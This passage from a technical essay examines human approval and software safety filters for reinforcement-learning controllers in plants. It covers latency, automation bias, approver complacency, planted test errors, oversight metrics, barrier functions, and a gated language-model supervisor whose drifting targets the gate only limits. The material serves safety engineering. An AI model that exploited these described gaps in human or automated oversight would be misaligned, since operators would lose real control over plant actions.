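Another approach is to give the policy a process model's prediction of the readings at the time the action will take effect. This keeps the policy simpler but adds the model's errors, which grow the further ahead it predicts.

Neither method removes the delay. A policy that accounts for the delay can only act earlier or more cautiously. It also becomes suited to that particular delay, which matters if a plant starts in approval mode and later switches to direct control, as ENEOS Materials did at Yokkaichi. Removing the approval step shortens the delay, so engineers should test the policy again under the new conditions. A simple precaution in approval mode is to run the policy again when the operator clicks "accept". If the new recommendation differs from the old one by more than a set amount, the software shows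 the operator the new recommendation instead of applying the old one.

### Tasks too fast for approval

In robot assembly, actions come too fast for a person to approve each one. The policy in *SHaRe-RL* sends a new target ten times a second to a robot arm pushing an industrial connector into a socket with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. A conventional control loop beneath the policy runs 500 times a second. One attempt lasts up to nine seconds, or 90 actions.

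The operator intervened during training instead, taking over whenever the robot was going wrong, often at first and not at all by the end of the three hours. The trained policy then succeeded in all 20 test attempts without help and took 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 for a skilled person steering the same arm. When the takeovers were removed from training, the success rate fell to 45%. The effect is large, but it rests on two training runs for each method.

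Software limits the force while the robot works. If F is the measured contact force, the largest force the policy can command in a given direction is

F_max · [a + (1 − a)·exp(−F/c)]

where a and c are constants that the engineer chooses. In free space F is zero, and the arm can use the full 30 newtons. On contact the limit shrinks, and the constants make it settle at 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water. In 20 test collisions with a rigid stop, the policy's place was taken by a fixed command of 20 newtons, and the force came to within 1 newton of the target in 0.3 seconds on average. For those 0.3 seconds it could be higher, so the parts still have to survive a brief knock. A person would barely have begun to react.

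Human takeover during training can require fairly little of a person's time. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit window units into wall openings with 2 mm of clearance on each side. The robot needed 12 to 15 minutes of human control in three hours of training and then seated every window. Training with real windows and walls may well require more human control.

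When a person can walk up to a robot, the process safety time depends on how fast the person walks. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* gives 1.6 metres a second as the walking speed generally used in machine-safety standards. At that speed, if a sensor detects somebody 1.2 metres from the robot's arm, the sensor, logic and brakes have a total of 0.75 seconds to stop the arm.

In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported an extreme case, in which a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning controlled the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The policy set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The target plasma shapes were unstable, so the plasma would be lost if a correction came late. People chose these shapes before each experiment, but they could not have approved any of the roughly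 20,000 actions the policy took during the couple of seconds it lasted.

### Where the network has to run

Without a person in the loop, the only remaining delays come from the computer and the network. Engineers then have to choose whether to run the policy in a distant data centre ("the cloud") or on a computer at the plant ("the edge").

At a forge in Karlskoga, Sweden, steel rods pass through a 25-metre furnace whose electric coils heat them to more than 1,100 °C. Ahmed, Azzalin and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Manufacturing*, designed a system that uses deep reinforcement learning to adjust the coils' power. They ruled out commercial cloud services because of the company's security requirements and because the rods keep moving and can overheat.

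The plant's engineers set a one-second deadline for power changes, since faster changes would not help much and could make the furnace unstable. In logs covering two to three months, the software took an average of 4.1 milliseconds to choose a power setting and 9.9 milliseconds to send it on. Reading the sensor data had the least time to spare. Up to 200 records arrived each second, which left 5 milliseconds for each, and reading one took 4.6 milliseconds.

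These figures make the argument from speed look weaker than the argument from security. The three steps take less than 20 milliseconds in total, so adding a cloud round trip of, say, 100 milliseconds would normally still fit within the one-second limit. But a cloud connection can occasionally be delayed by several seconds or fail altogether. Engineers therefore need to compare the deadline with the longest delay they can expect, rather than the average, and plan for longer delays. Google could run its cooling controller from the cloud because the controller acted every five minutes and local rules took over when contact failed.

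Even an ordinary computer at the plant may not keep regular enough timing for control loops that work in milliseconds. Electronic Design's *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026) describes a design in which a real-time processor runs the control loop on a strict schedule, while a separate processor runs the neural network and any learning more slowly. The assembly robot's two speeds follow much the same pattern.

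### What a late decision costs

Most late decisions in a plant waste money but hurt nobody. If the column's policy finds a way to save 0.3 tonnes of steam an hour, an operator who takes five minutes to approve it wastes 25 kilograms of steam. At the Swedish forge, poor heating control turns rods into scrap. The operators manage normal production easily but struggle during stoppages, when they have to keep the rods warm by moving them back and forth. The parts that stop between coils cool down, which leaves hot and cold stripes. A slow approval step would probably make the stripes worse, but the damage would still be limited to scrapped rods.

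Plants already sort alarms by what they protect against. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, gives an example in which alarms about equipment reliability and product quality are usually general alarms, while those that protect against major accidents need extra documentation, training and testing. Engineers could sort a controller's actions similarly, by what would happen if approval came ten minutes late.

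Some delays end in a trip, when the safety system shuts the process down. If the shutdown works, nobody gets hurt, but exida puts the lost production at an oil refinery at more than a million dollars an hour. There is also a risk that the safety system will fail. If it fails once in every 100 times the process needs it, and late approvals raise the number of times from one in ten years to one a year, the expected rate of accidents rises from one in 1,000 years to one in 100.

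## Whether people who approve actions catch the mistakes

Approval protects a plant only if the approver notices a bad proposal and rejects it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt that people can do this reliably. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left mostly to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and people do both badly. Even a motivated person can't keep watching a display for much more than half an hour when little happens on it. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they face the hardest cases with little recent practice.

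Bainbridge also argued that if a plant uses a computer because the computer can weigh more information than a person in the time available, the person can't check a decision by redoing the work, and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. On the distillation column, an operator would probably question a proposal to double the steam, but would have little basis for preferring 4.2 tonnes an hour to 4.3. Operators may therefore catch gross errors but often miss subtle ones.

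### A simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested DRL recommendations on people in a simulated control room. The simulated plant makes 10,000 kilograms of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air, and has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant.

The recommendations came from two pieces of software. An influence diagram, a network of probabilities built here from the plant's physical equations, detected the fault and selected the steps of the written procedure that applied. When a step needed an exact number, a DRL policy supplied it. The screen displayed that number only if it fell within the influence diagram's recommended range, and otherwise displayed the range alone. For one fault, the range for the nitrogen flow was 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the policy supplied 5.6.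 Participants acknowledged the recommendation and made the change by hand.

Each participant dealt with three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow manually.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime so that the tank doesn't lose pressure too fast.
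- A cooling control fails and alarms flood the screen. The operator has to keep the reactor from overheating until a colleague out in the plant can repair the fault.

*Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes 92 participants with an average age of 25, most of them master's students in chemical engineering in Turin. The researchers split them into four groups with increasing support. The relevant comparison appears to be between the last two groups. Both had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, but only one had the AI recommendations. On average, people in both groups rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5, so the results are weak evidence about operators with 20 years on one unit.

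Abbas and colleagues report a total of 47 people but groups of 23 and 25, which add up to 48. The 25 is probably an error, because splitting 92 people equally into four groups gives 23 per group, and one of their figure captions also counts 23 people with AI support. In a later analysis, *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) state that all four groups had 23 members, and they use data from 21 people in each of the two groups.

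That later analysis separates the three faults, which turns out to be important.

| Measure | Pressure control fault | Nitrogen supply fault | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | No clear difference |
| Time to recover | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | Does not apply |
| Closeness to the written procedure | No clear difference | Closer with AI | No clear difference |
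| Number of alarms | Fewer with AI | Fewer with AI | No clear difference |
| Consequence for the plant | No clear difference | Better with AI | No clear difference |
| Error rate | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Abbas and colleagues found that, averaged over all three faults, the group with AI was faster, followed the procedures more closely and felt less workload, while the consequences for the plant were about the same. They also rated the group's overall performance higher, although they had rated it lower in a preprint of the same work, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024). The journal version is probably right, because Amazu and colleagues also found better overall performance with AI for the first two faults. But for those faults the rating only ranks people by how quickly they recovered, so it repeats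 the finding about speed.

The recommendations were least useful in the alarm flood, when operators most needed help. The policy's ideal cooling setting kept rising and falling, and participants could not follow it closely by hand. The group with AI became less accurate there and reported a heavier load. Amazu and colleagues also compared the first two groups and found that prioritising the alarms, a much simpler measure, was associated with fewer errors in the flood (p = 0.034). But they ran about 30 tests on those groups, so one or two results that strong would be likely by chance.

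### Did the recommendations reduce awareness?

Situational awareness means knowing what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. An approver needs it to recognise a proposal that doesn't fit the situation. Abbas and colleagues report lower awareness scores with AI on two scales in their results, but write in their abstract and conclusion that awareness increased.

The scores are hard to interpret. On one scale, participants rated their own situation. The journal's printed formula subtracts the attention a person has available from the demands of the task, so a lower score would be better. The usual formula for this scale works the other way round. For the other scale, researchers asked questions during the session and scored the answers. Amazu and colleagues explain that most participants got these questions at fixed times, around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, whereas people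 with AI got them immediately after particular actions. Researchers also asked people with AI some questions about the recommendation instead of the alarm.

The eye-tracking data are perhaps more useful. With AI support, people looked mostly at the recommendation and the control they had to adjust, and less at the written procedure. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, warn that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the system's guidance. The experiment gives some support to this concern but doesn't establish that awareness falls.

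The study also can't show whether people who approve actions catch mistakes, because it contained no deliberately bad recommendations. Abbas and colleagues treated the policy's advice as ideal and counted any departure from it as an error, so a participant who accepted everything without thinking would have scored very well.

One participant checked the AI's advice against the procedures, and had slower recoveries and more alarms than another who relied on the AI alone. A participant who ignored the advice and failed gave the AI a higher trust score than one who had followed it. Each comparison involves only two people, so neither supports a general conclusion. But careful approvers will look worse than trusting ones in any experiment where the advice is always right, because checking it only adds time.

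### Experiments in which the advice was wrong

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that alerted them to events but was sometimes wrong. When the computer failed to report an event, 59% of the students relying on it responded correctly, compared with 97% of those working without it. Students also often followed a wrong instruction from the computer when the gauges plainly contradicted it. This tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without adequate checking is called automation bias.

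In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied how people check automated advice in a simulated process control task, which is closer to plant work. They gave 24 people software that diagnosed faults and recorded which readings each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis. People generally looked at fewer readings than they needed to confirm the diagnosis. When the software eventually gave a wrong one, the people who followed it tended to have checked the least. Some people who checked too little did not follow it, so a plant might see months of good results from approvers who hardly check.

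*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but people coped worse when it failed. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to recommending or choosing an action. A controller in approval mode is in the riskier category because it proposes setpoints. A screen that showed only a forecast and left the choice to the operator would be in the safer one, but would give the operator less help.

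Mistakes are also harder to catch when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When one image in 100 did, they missed 30%. Judging a change in steam flow is a different task from visual search. But if the effect carries over, approvers may catch a smaller share of a policy's errors as engineers make those errors rarer.

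### Skills that fade

An approver who spots a bad proposal may still have to decide what to do instead, or run the unit by hand. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact even if they had practised little. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

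An operator in approval mode seems likely to lose the same kind of skill. The operator will easily remember how to type a steam setpoint, but the policy now works out which setpoint the column needs when the feed changes.

More recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so other changes at the centres might explain some of the drop. If AI caused the drop, experienced doctors lost skill within months, even though they were still doing the procedure themselves.

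### Overrides in working plants

The best evidence would be data from plants on how often operators reject a recommendation and how often they are right to do so. Few such figures have been published, even for the best-known deployments.

Plants with MPC commonly track its uptime, the share of time that operators leave it switched on. This is a rough measure of acceptance. If an MPC is on 85% of the time, the other 15% might be due to faulty sensors, maintenance, a badly tuned controller or an operator who prefers manual control. Uptime doesn't distinguish between these causes or show whether switching off was the right decision.

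Hospitals have better records, because their prescribing software logs each warning and the doctor's response. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that doctors overrode 53% of warnings, and that about half of a sample of those overrides were appropriate. These rates don't apply to industrial control, because a drug warning comes after the doctor has made a decision, whereas a controller's proposal comes before the operator has made one. Plants can still use the study's method, which requires someone to review a sample of decisions afterwards and judge each one.

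In a plant, it would be hard to tell whether an operator was right to reject a proposed action, because nobody sees what the action would have done. Engineers can at least check the operator's reason. If the operator suspected a faulty thermometer and a technician later confirmed the fault, the rejection was probably right. A reason such as "didn't look right" is much harder to judge, even though it may reflect long experience.

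### Ten bad proposals in ten thousand

Suppose a policy proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them bad, and the approver catches 70% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad proposals | 7 | 3 |
| 9,990 good proposals | about 500 | about 9,490 |

Only 7 of roughly 507 rejections, or 1.4%, are justified. If engineers review the rejections and tell the operator about the mistakes, the operator will mostly hear about good proposals they wrongly blocked. The natural response is to reject fewer proposals, which would also let more bad ones through.

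The column's policy makes 288 proposals a day, so 10,000 take about five weeks. At one minute each, reviewing them takes 167 hours, or about 24 hours for each bad proposal stopped. If each wrongly blocked proposal wastes 25 kilograms of steam before the next one arrives, the 500 wrongly blocked proposals waste 12.5 tonnes, or about 1.8 tonnes for each bad proposal stopped. Ignoring the operator's time, approval is worthwhile if the average bad action would do more damage than that steam is worth. Half an hour of off-specification product could easily cost more, so approval can make sense even when nearly all the rejections are mistakes.

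The comparison changes if approvers become complacent. Suppose that six months later the same operator catches 40% of bad proposals and wrongly rejects 0.5% of good ones. Over five weeks, the operator blocks only about 50 good proposals, so the plant runs more smoothly and everybody is happier with the system, but six bad actions get through instead of three. An operator who accepted every proposal would be right 99.9% of the time while catching none of the bad ones.

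An operator who catches 70% of bad proposals on average may also catch far fewer at some times than at others. If half the bad proposals come in quiet periods, when the operator catches 90% of them, and half come during upsets, when the operator catches 50%, the average is 70%. Most of the missed mistakes then occur during upsets, when the plant has the least margin.

Adding a second approver would probably reduce missed errors by much less than it would if the two people checked independently. Two independent approvers who each miss 30% of errors would both miss only 9%. But in a control room they would see the same screen and the same faulty reading, and each might rely on the other to check.

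### Better explanations

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a 2021 experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, where workers inspected electronic products with the help of an AI system. Some saw only the system's verdict, while others also saw a heat map marking the part of the image that had influenced the verdict. The 48 workers in the final sample had almost 14 years' experience on average. Performance was 7.7 percentage points higher with heat maps.

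This is encouraging because the participants were real workers doing their usual task. But a heat map directs the inspector to something visible, such as a solder joint, which the inspector can then check for defects. An explanation for adding steam to a column might be that the temperature near the bottom is low. The operator can check that the reading is low, but can't check in advance whether the steam will help.

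Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was correct. A persuasive explanation can therefore make an operator more likely to approve a mistake. In a plant, the most useful explanation would help the operator find a fault. For example, the screen could show the reading that most influenced the proposal beside two neighbouring readings that should agree with it. If the first reading came from a failed thermometer, the operator could see that it disagreed with the others.

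### Planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. If a screener misses one, the machine reveals the test. A plant could test its operators in a similar way by occasionally showing them a deliberately bad proposal, which the software would block even if they accepted it.

A plant could measure its catch rate in a reasonable time by planting errors among the proposals that operators review. With only 10 real errors in five weeks, and no certainty about which proposals they were, engineers could wait years for a reliable figure. If an operator catches 70 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 60% and 80%. If the operator catches 14 of 20, the range is roughly 50% to 90%, which is too wide to tell a good approver from a mediocre one.

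Deliberately adding bad proposals may also improve attention, because errors are no longer so rare. Adding 100 bad proposals to a set of 10,000 raises their share from 0.1% to 1.1%. Bahner and colleagues tested a related idea. People who had experienced a few software failures in training checked the software's diagnoses more carefully, but this did not ensure that they rejected a wrong one.

Planting errors in a live control room could mislead operators about the state of the plant, so the software should reveal each test as soon as the operator has responded, and it should not run tests during an upset. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. If engineers plant only absurd proposals, such as doubling the steam, operators will get better at catching those but not necessarily subtler errors. Past incidents and the policy's failures in simulation would be better sources of test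 errors.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A plant could let routine proposals go ahead and ask for approval only when something suggests a mistake. Suppose software flags 200 of the 10,000 proposals, including 8 of the 10 bad ones. If the operator has more time for each and catches 85% of the flagged errors, they stop about 7, as before. With the same 5% rate of wrong rejections, the operator blocks about 10 good proposals instead of 500. Even at five minutes each, the reviews take less than 17 hours instead of 167.

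All of this depends on the software flagging the bad proposals. When a policy relies on a faulty thermometer, its confidence may be as high as usual. If the software flags only 3 of the 10 bad proposals, the operator will stop two or three at most, and the other seven will go ahead without review.

A flag is more useful if it doesn't come from the policy itself. The formaldehyde system had such a flag, which compared the DRL policy's number with a range from a separate model. When the two disagreed, Abbas and colleagues had the system hide the number from the operator. A plant could instead use the disagreement to ask for a review. It could also send operators a random sample of unflagged proposals, to give engineers some idea of what the flag was missing.

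### Practice by hand

If operators lose the ability to choose setpoints, a plant could schedule regular practice, either in shifts of manual control or on a training simulator. Manual shifts are more realistic, but the plant gives up the learned controller's savings during them. A simulator can include emergencies that nobody would create on a real column. The results from the airline pilots suggest that practice should concentrate on diagnosis and planning, and include moving the controls only as part of that.

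Approval can include some practice. For one proposal in 20, say, operators could enter their own setpoint before they see the policy's choice. The column's operators would together make about 14 such decisions a day. The policy's choice can't bias them before they see it, and a large gap between the two values is a good reason to look more closely. Operators may find this tedious, particularly if nobody uses the differences.

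### Real and nominal oversight

A plant's records can show human approval for every action even if nobody thought about any of them. Managers can check the logs for signs of unthinking approval, but each measure can be misleading.

| Measure | Possible sign of nominal oversight | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Close to zero for weeks | The policy has improved |
| Time per decision | Two seconds for a large change | The operator was already watching that part of the plant |
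| Screens opened before accepting | None | The relevant screen was already open |
| Response to planted errors | Most get through | The planted errors were harder than real ones |
| Differences between shifts | One shift rejects ten times as many as another | The shifts face different conditions, such as feed changes in the daytime |

Rejection rates and decision times are easy to collect and most useful together. If the rejection rate falls while operators take as long as before and still catch planted errors, the policy has probably improved. If decision times have fallen to a few seconds and operators miss planted errors, their approval is little evidence that an action is safe.

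Amazu and colleagues argue for using data of this kind because plants already record much of it. Eye-tracking glasses and skin sensors might reveal more about attention, but operators are unlikely to wear them every day. Abbas and colleagues also used logs to predict which participants would fail. They trained a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of observations, on process readings, alarms and participants' actions. It identified failures in the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy, in some cases well in advance. They determined which hidden state meant failure by comparing the model's output with participants known to have failed, so the model may be less accurate for new people.

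Operators also change their behaviour once they know about measures like these. If managers set a minimum of 30 seconds per decision, operators can wait 30 seconds and then click. Planted errors are harder to game, as long as operators can't recognise them. I would trust the figures more from a plant that used them to reduce the number of approvals or improve the screen than from one that used them to discipline operators.

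### A trial with experienced operators

A convincing trial would use experienced operators, a simulator of a plant they know, and a policy that is sometimes wrong. Such a setting is feasible, since *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a study of electricity grid operators in a replica control room with 16 consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. The researchers looked for people with substantial expertise and studied how each worked with a machine-learning recommender.

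The trial would first measure how well each operator runs the unit without help. Without this baseline, researchers can't tell whether an approver missed an error because of the recommendation or would have missed it anyway. In the experiment described in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, all participants likewise did a simulated quality-control task by hand before getting help from an alarm system, which was more accurate for half of them than for the other half.

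The organisers would then randomly assign operators to approval mode, a veto window or supervised autonomy, and give them all the same proposals, including the same bad ones. Some of the bad proposals should come from a faulty sensor, some from maintenance work that isn't reflected in the policy's inputs, and some from conditions outside its training data. Some should be large and others subtle, and a few should arrive during an alarm flood.

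At the column's pace, an operator would see 144 proposals in a 12-hour shift. If one proposal in 1,000 were bad, an operator would meet one about every seven shifts, and the trial would take far too long. One bad proposal per shift is more practical. With 20 operators in each arrangement working five shifts each, each arrangement would face 100 bad proposals. That should be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 70% from 50%, but not from 65%. Because more frequent errors are easier to catch, the results would probably overstate how well approvers catch mistakes, so a few operators should continue for several months with much rarer errors. At the end, the policy should fail completely so that everyone has to run the unit by hand.

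The organisers should also run every bad proposal through an automatic check. The most important number for approval is how many of the errors missed by this check are stopped by a person. If operators catch most of the maintenance and sensor errors that the software misses, the plant has a good reason to keep requiring their approval. If they mainly reject proposals that the software would have blocked anyway, their time would be better spent elsewhere.

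## Whether software limits can replace human approval

A safety filter applies the same test to every proposed action, so it avoids the lapses of attention that weaken human approval. But it checks only for conditions that engineers have written into it, so whether it can replace a human approver depends on how much of the danger they can describe in advance.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general design, with examples mostly from aerospace. The filter receives the current state and the proposed action, and outputs the safe action closest to the proposal. Because the filter does not depend on how the policy works, engineers can retrain the policy without verifying the filter again. An operator who had learned when to trust the old policy would have to relearn this for the new one.

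### Clamps and shields

The simplest filter is a clamp, which replaces any value outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it:

u_applied = max(u_min, min(u_max, u))

A clamp that keeps the distillation column's steam flow between 3.6 and 4.4 tonnes an hour changes a proposal of 5.0 to 4.4. A rate limit restricts the size of each change in the same way, and the rule-based limits at Yokkaichi probably worked similarly. A clamp guarantees that the steam flow stays in range but does not use the plant's readings, so it keeps the column safe only if every flow in the range is harmless in every state the column can reach.

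A shield limits which actions a policy can take, depending on the plant's state. For example, if a policy can set a tank's inlet valve to low, medium or high, the shield removes "high" when the tank is nearly full. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents a way to build shields automatically from a simplified model of the process and a set of formal rules, which can cover sequences of events as well as single limits. Shielding also improved learning in most of the paper's experiments.

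The guarantee fails if the real tank can do something that the simplified model leaves out, such as filling through a second, leaking valve. According to the paper, somebody has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. No method can avoid this if an action's safety depends on the state of the system.

### Within every limit but too late to recover

A filter that only checked whether the plant was within its limits would often act too late. Suppose a tank is 10 points below its high-level limit, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the level is rising at 5 points a minute. The fallback controller closes the inlet gradually, which slows the rise by 1 point a minute every minute. Before the level stops rising, it goes up by another

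5² / (2 × 1) = 12.5 points

and passes the limit. At 4 points a minute it would have gone up by only 8. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet. A filter therefore has to keep the plant in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback can keep it within limits indefinitely.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of a Simplex arrangement: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In a common version, the monitor uses a model of the plant to predict the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over.

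The plant provably stays recoverable, however bad the policy is, because it starts in a recoverable state, the monitor passes only actions that lead to another recoverable state, and the fallback keeps it in recoverable states. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this condition for lasting safety.

The hard part is working out which states are recoverable. Wang and colleagues recommend conventional numerical methods for systems with few state variables and known equations, and learning-based methods for larger ones. A learned map of the recoverable states has its own errors, so engineers would have to test the filter much as they test the policy.

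### The barrier condition, worked through

A Simplex monitor leaves the policy alone until the plant is about to become unrecoverable, and then overrides it completely. A control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. It is a formula, h, for the remaining margin, and for the tank it can simply be the limit minus the level. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) gives the condition that every action has to meet:

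h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the margin that the policy may use in one step. If the tank level is 10 points below its limit and γ is 0.2, the next margin must be at least 8, so the level may rise by at most 2 points. If the policy proposes an inflow that would raise it by 3.5, the filter cuts the inflow until the predicted rise is 2. The allowance then falls to 20% of 8, or 1.6 points, at the next step and 1.28 at the one after, so the level keeps approaching the limit without crossing it.

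With γ = 1, the policy could use all 10 points at once. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that smaller values of γ keep the plant further from the limit. The guarantee holds only if the plant meets the condition at every step. With several inputs and limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

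The guarantee also depends on how accurately the model predicts the next level. Suppose a leaking valve adds 1 point at every step and the model omits the leak. If the policy always uses its full allowance, the margin falls from 10 to 7, 4.6, 2.7 and 1.1, and after the fifth step the tank is over its limit, even though the filter approved every action. Engineers can prevent this by subtracting the largest plausible error from each allowance. With an error of up to 1 point, the first allowance shrinks from 2 points to 1.

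The filter also needs a permitted action to choose, and it has none if another stream raises the level by 3 points even with the inlet shut. The margin can also be adequate at two successive readings but inadequate between them. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) deals with this by bounding how much the condition can change between readings. Dead time causes more trouble in process plants. If cooling takes eight minutes to affect a reactor, adjusting it now cannot change the margin five minutes from now, so the filter has to apply the condition to a prediction further ahead.

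Even a correct filter can make control worse. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) reports that a filter may degrade the stability of the controller it wraps, and proposes adjusting the filter and controller together. This loses some of the convenience of a filter that works with any policy.

### Filters that simulate ahead

Engineers may have no usable formula for the recoverable states of a large plant, so a predictive filter tests one state at a time. It predicts the state the proposed action would lead to, simulates the fallback from there, and allows the action only if the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a state that engineers have already shown to be safe. Without the final-state requirement, an action that would leave a reactor overheating after 31 minutes could pass a 30-minute test.

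The guarantee requires the simulation to be accurate over its whole length. Hobbs and colleagues note that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise, while shorter ones need a larger region of known safe states to aim for. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains the filter itself by reinforcement learning and tests it on simulated systems, including one with four connected tanks. But a plant that used such a filter would rely on one learned component to keep another safe.

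Look-ahead filters have already done better than people at keeping fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16s predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a fixed recovery manoeuvre, and takes control if that path would soon run into the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor called three times over the radio for the student to recover. The software rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

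The designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. They had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to decide that the system should intervene only within the last 1.5 seconds. One pilot thought that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off. The task suits software unusually well because there is one main hazard, its position is on a map, and the same manoeuvre nearly always helps, whereas few chemical plants have such a simple way to escape danger.

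| Filter | What it checks | What its guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp or rate limit | The proposed value or change | Every permitted value is harmless in every state |
| Shield | Whether the action is on the list for the current state | The simplified model covers everything the plant can do |
| Simplex monitor | Whether the fallback could recover from the next state | The map of recoverable states is right and the fallback works |
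| Barrier function | How fast the margin shrinks | The model's error has a known bound and a permitted action always exists |
| Predictive filter | A simulated future | The simulation is accurate and ends in a safe state |

All of them except the clamp also need correct readings.

### A gate on a simulated distillation column

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a kind of predictive filter on a simulated 40-stage column. Every five minutes, a large language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) rather than a DRL policy proposed purity targets for the top and bottom products, which an MPC then tried to reach. The results have some bearing on DRL because the filter works the same way whatever produces the proposals, but a language model and a DRL policy may make different mistakes.

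For each proposal, the filter, which Rosenthal calls a gate, copied the column's state and simulated the next 30 minutes with the proposed targets. It then checked the result against nine constraints covering purity, liquid levels, actuator limits, and whether flows and compositions were physically possible. If the simulation violated any constraint, the gate blocked the proposal, kept the last accepted targets and logged the violated constraint. The gate did not simulate a fallback or require the simulation to end in a safe state, so it lacked the full guarantee of a predictive filter.

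The comparison with MPC alone used the language model without the gate. When the column started far from its targets under unusual feed conditions, the language model's accumulated error at the 95th percentile of runs was 64% lower than the MPC's (58.6 against 162.1). However, about 416 of its 800 such runs failed, so the figure may mostly describe the runs that went well. When the column started on target and the feed then changed, the language model's error was about ten times the MPC's (3.90 against 0.38). A second language model also did worse than the MPC on this task, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

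The worst of these errors occurred because the language model sometimes used the drifting purity as a new target after a 20% increase in feed. The gate cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.46 to 0.77 at one operating point where this happened, and from 9.48 to 0.60 at another.

But the gate limited the drift without reversing it. The gate accepted the first small steps because they broke no constraint within 30 minutes. By the time it blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had already drifted, and none of the runs Rosenthal checked returned to the original purity within the hour. Adding one instruction to the language model's prompt worked better. At the first of these operating points, it reduced the number of runs with this failure from six in ten to none. The median error was 0.13 with the instruction and 0.49 with the gate.

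In the main test the gate blocked 590 proposals, 534 of them for the same reason. The top product's target purity and upper safety limit were both 99%. After three of the four kinds of feed change, the MPC settled 0.004 to 0.06 percentage points above the target, which the gate counted as a violation. At one operating point where the language model had behaved well on its own, the gate rejected the first target in all 50 runs. The runs ended there because there was no earlier target to keep.

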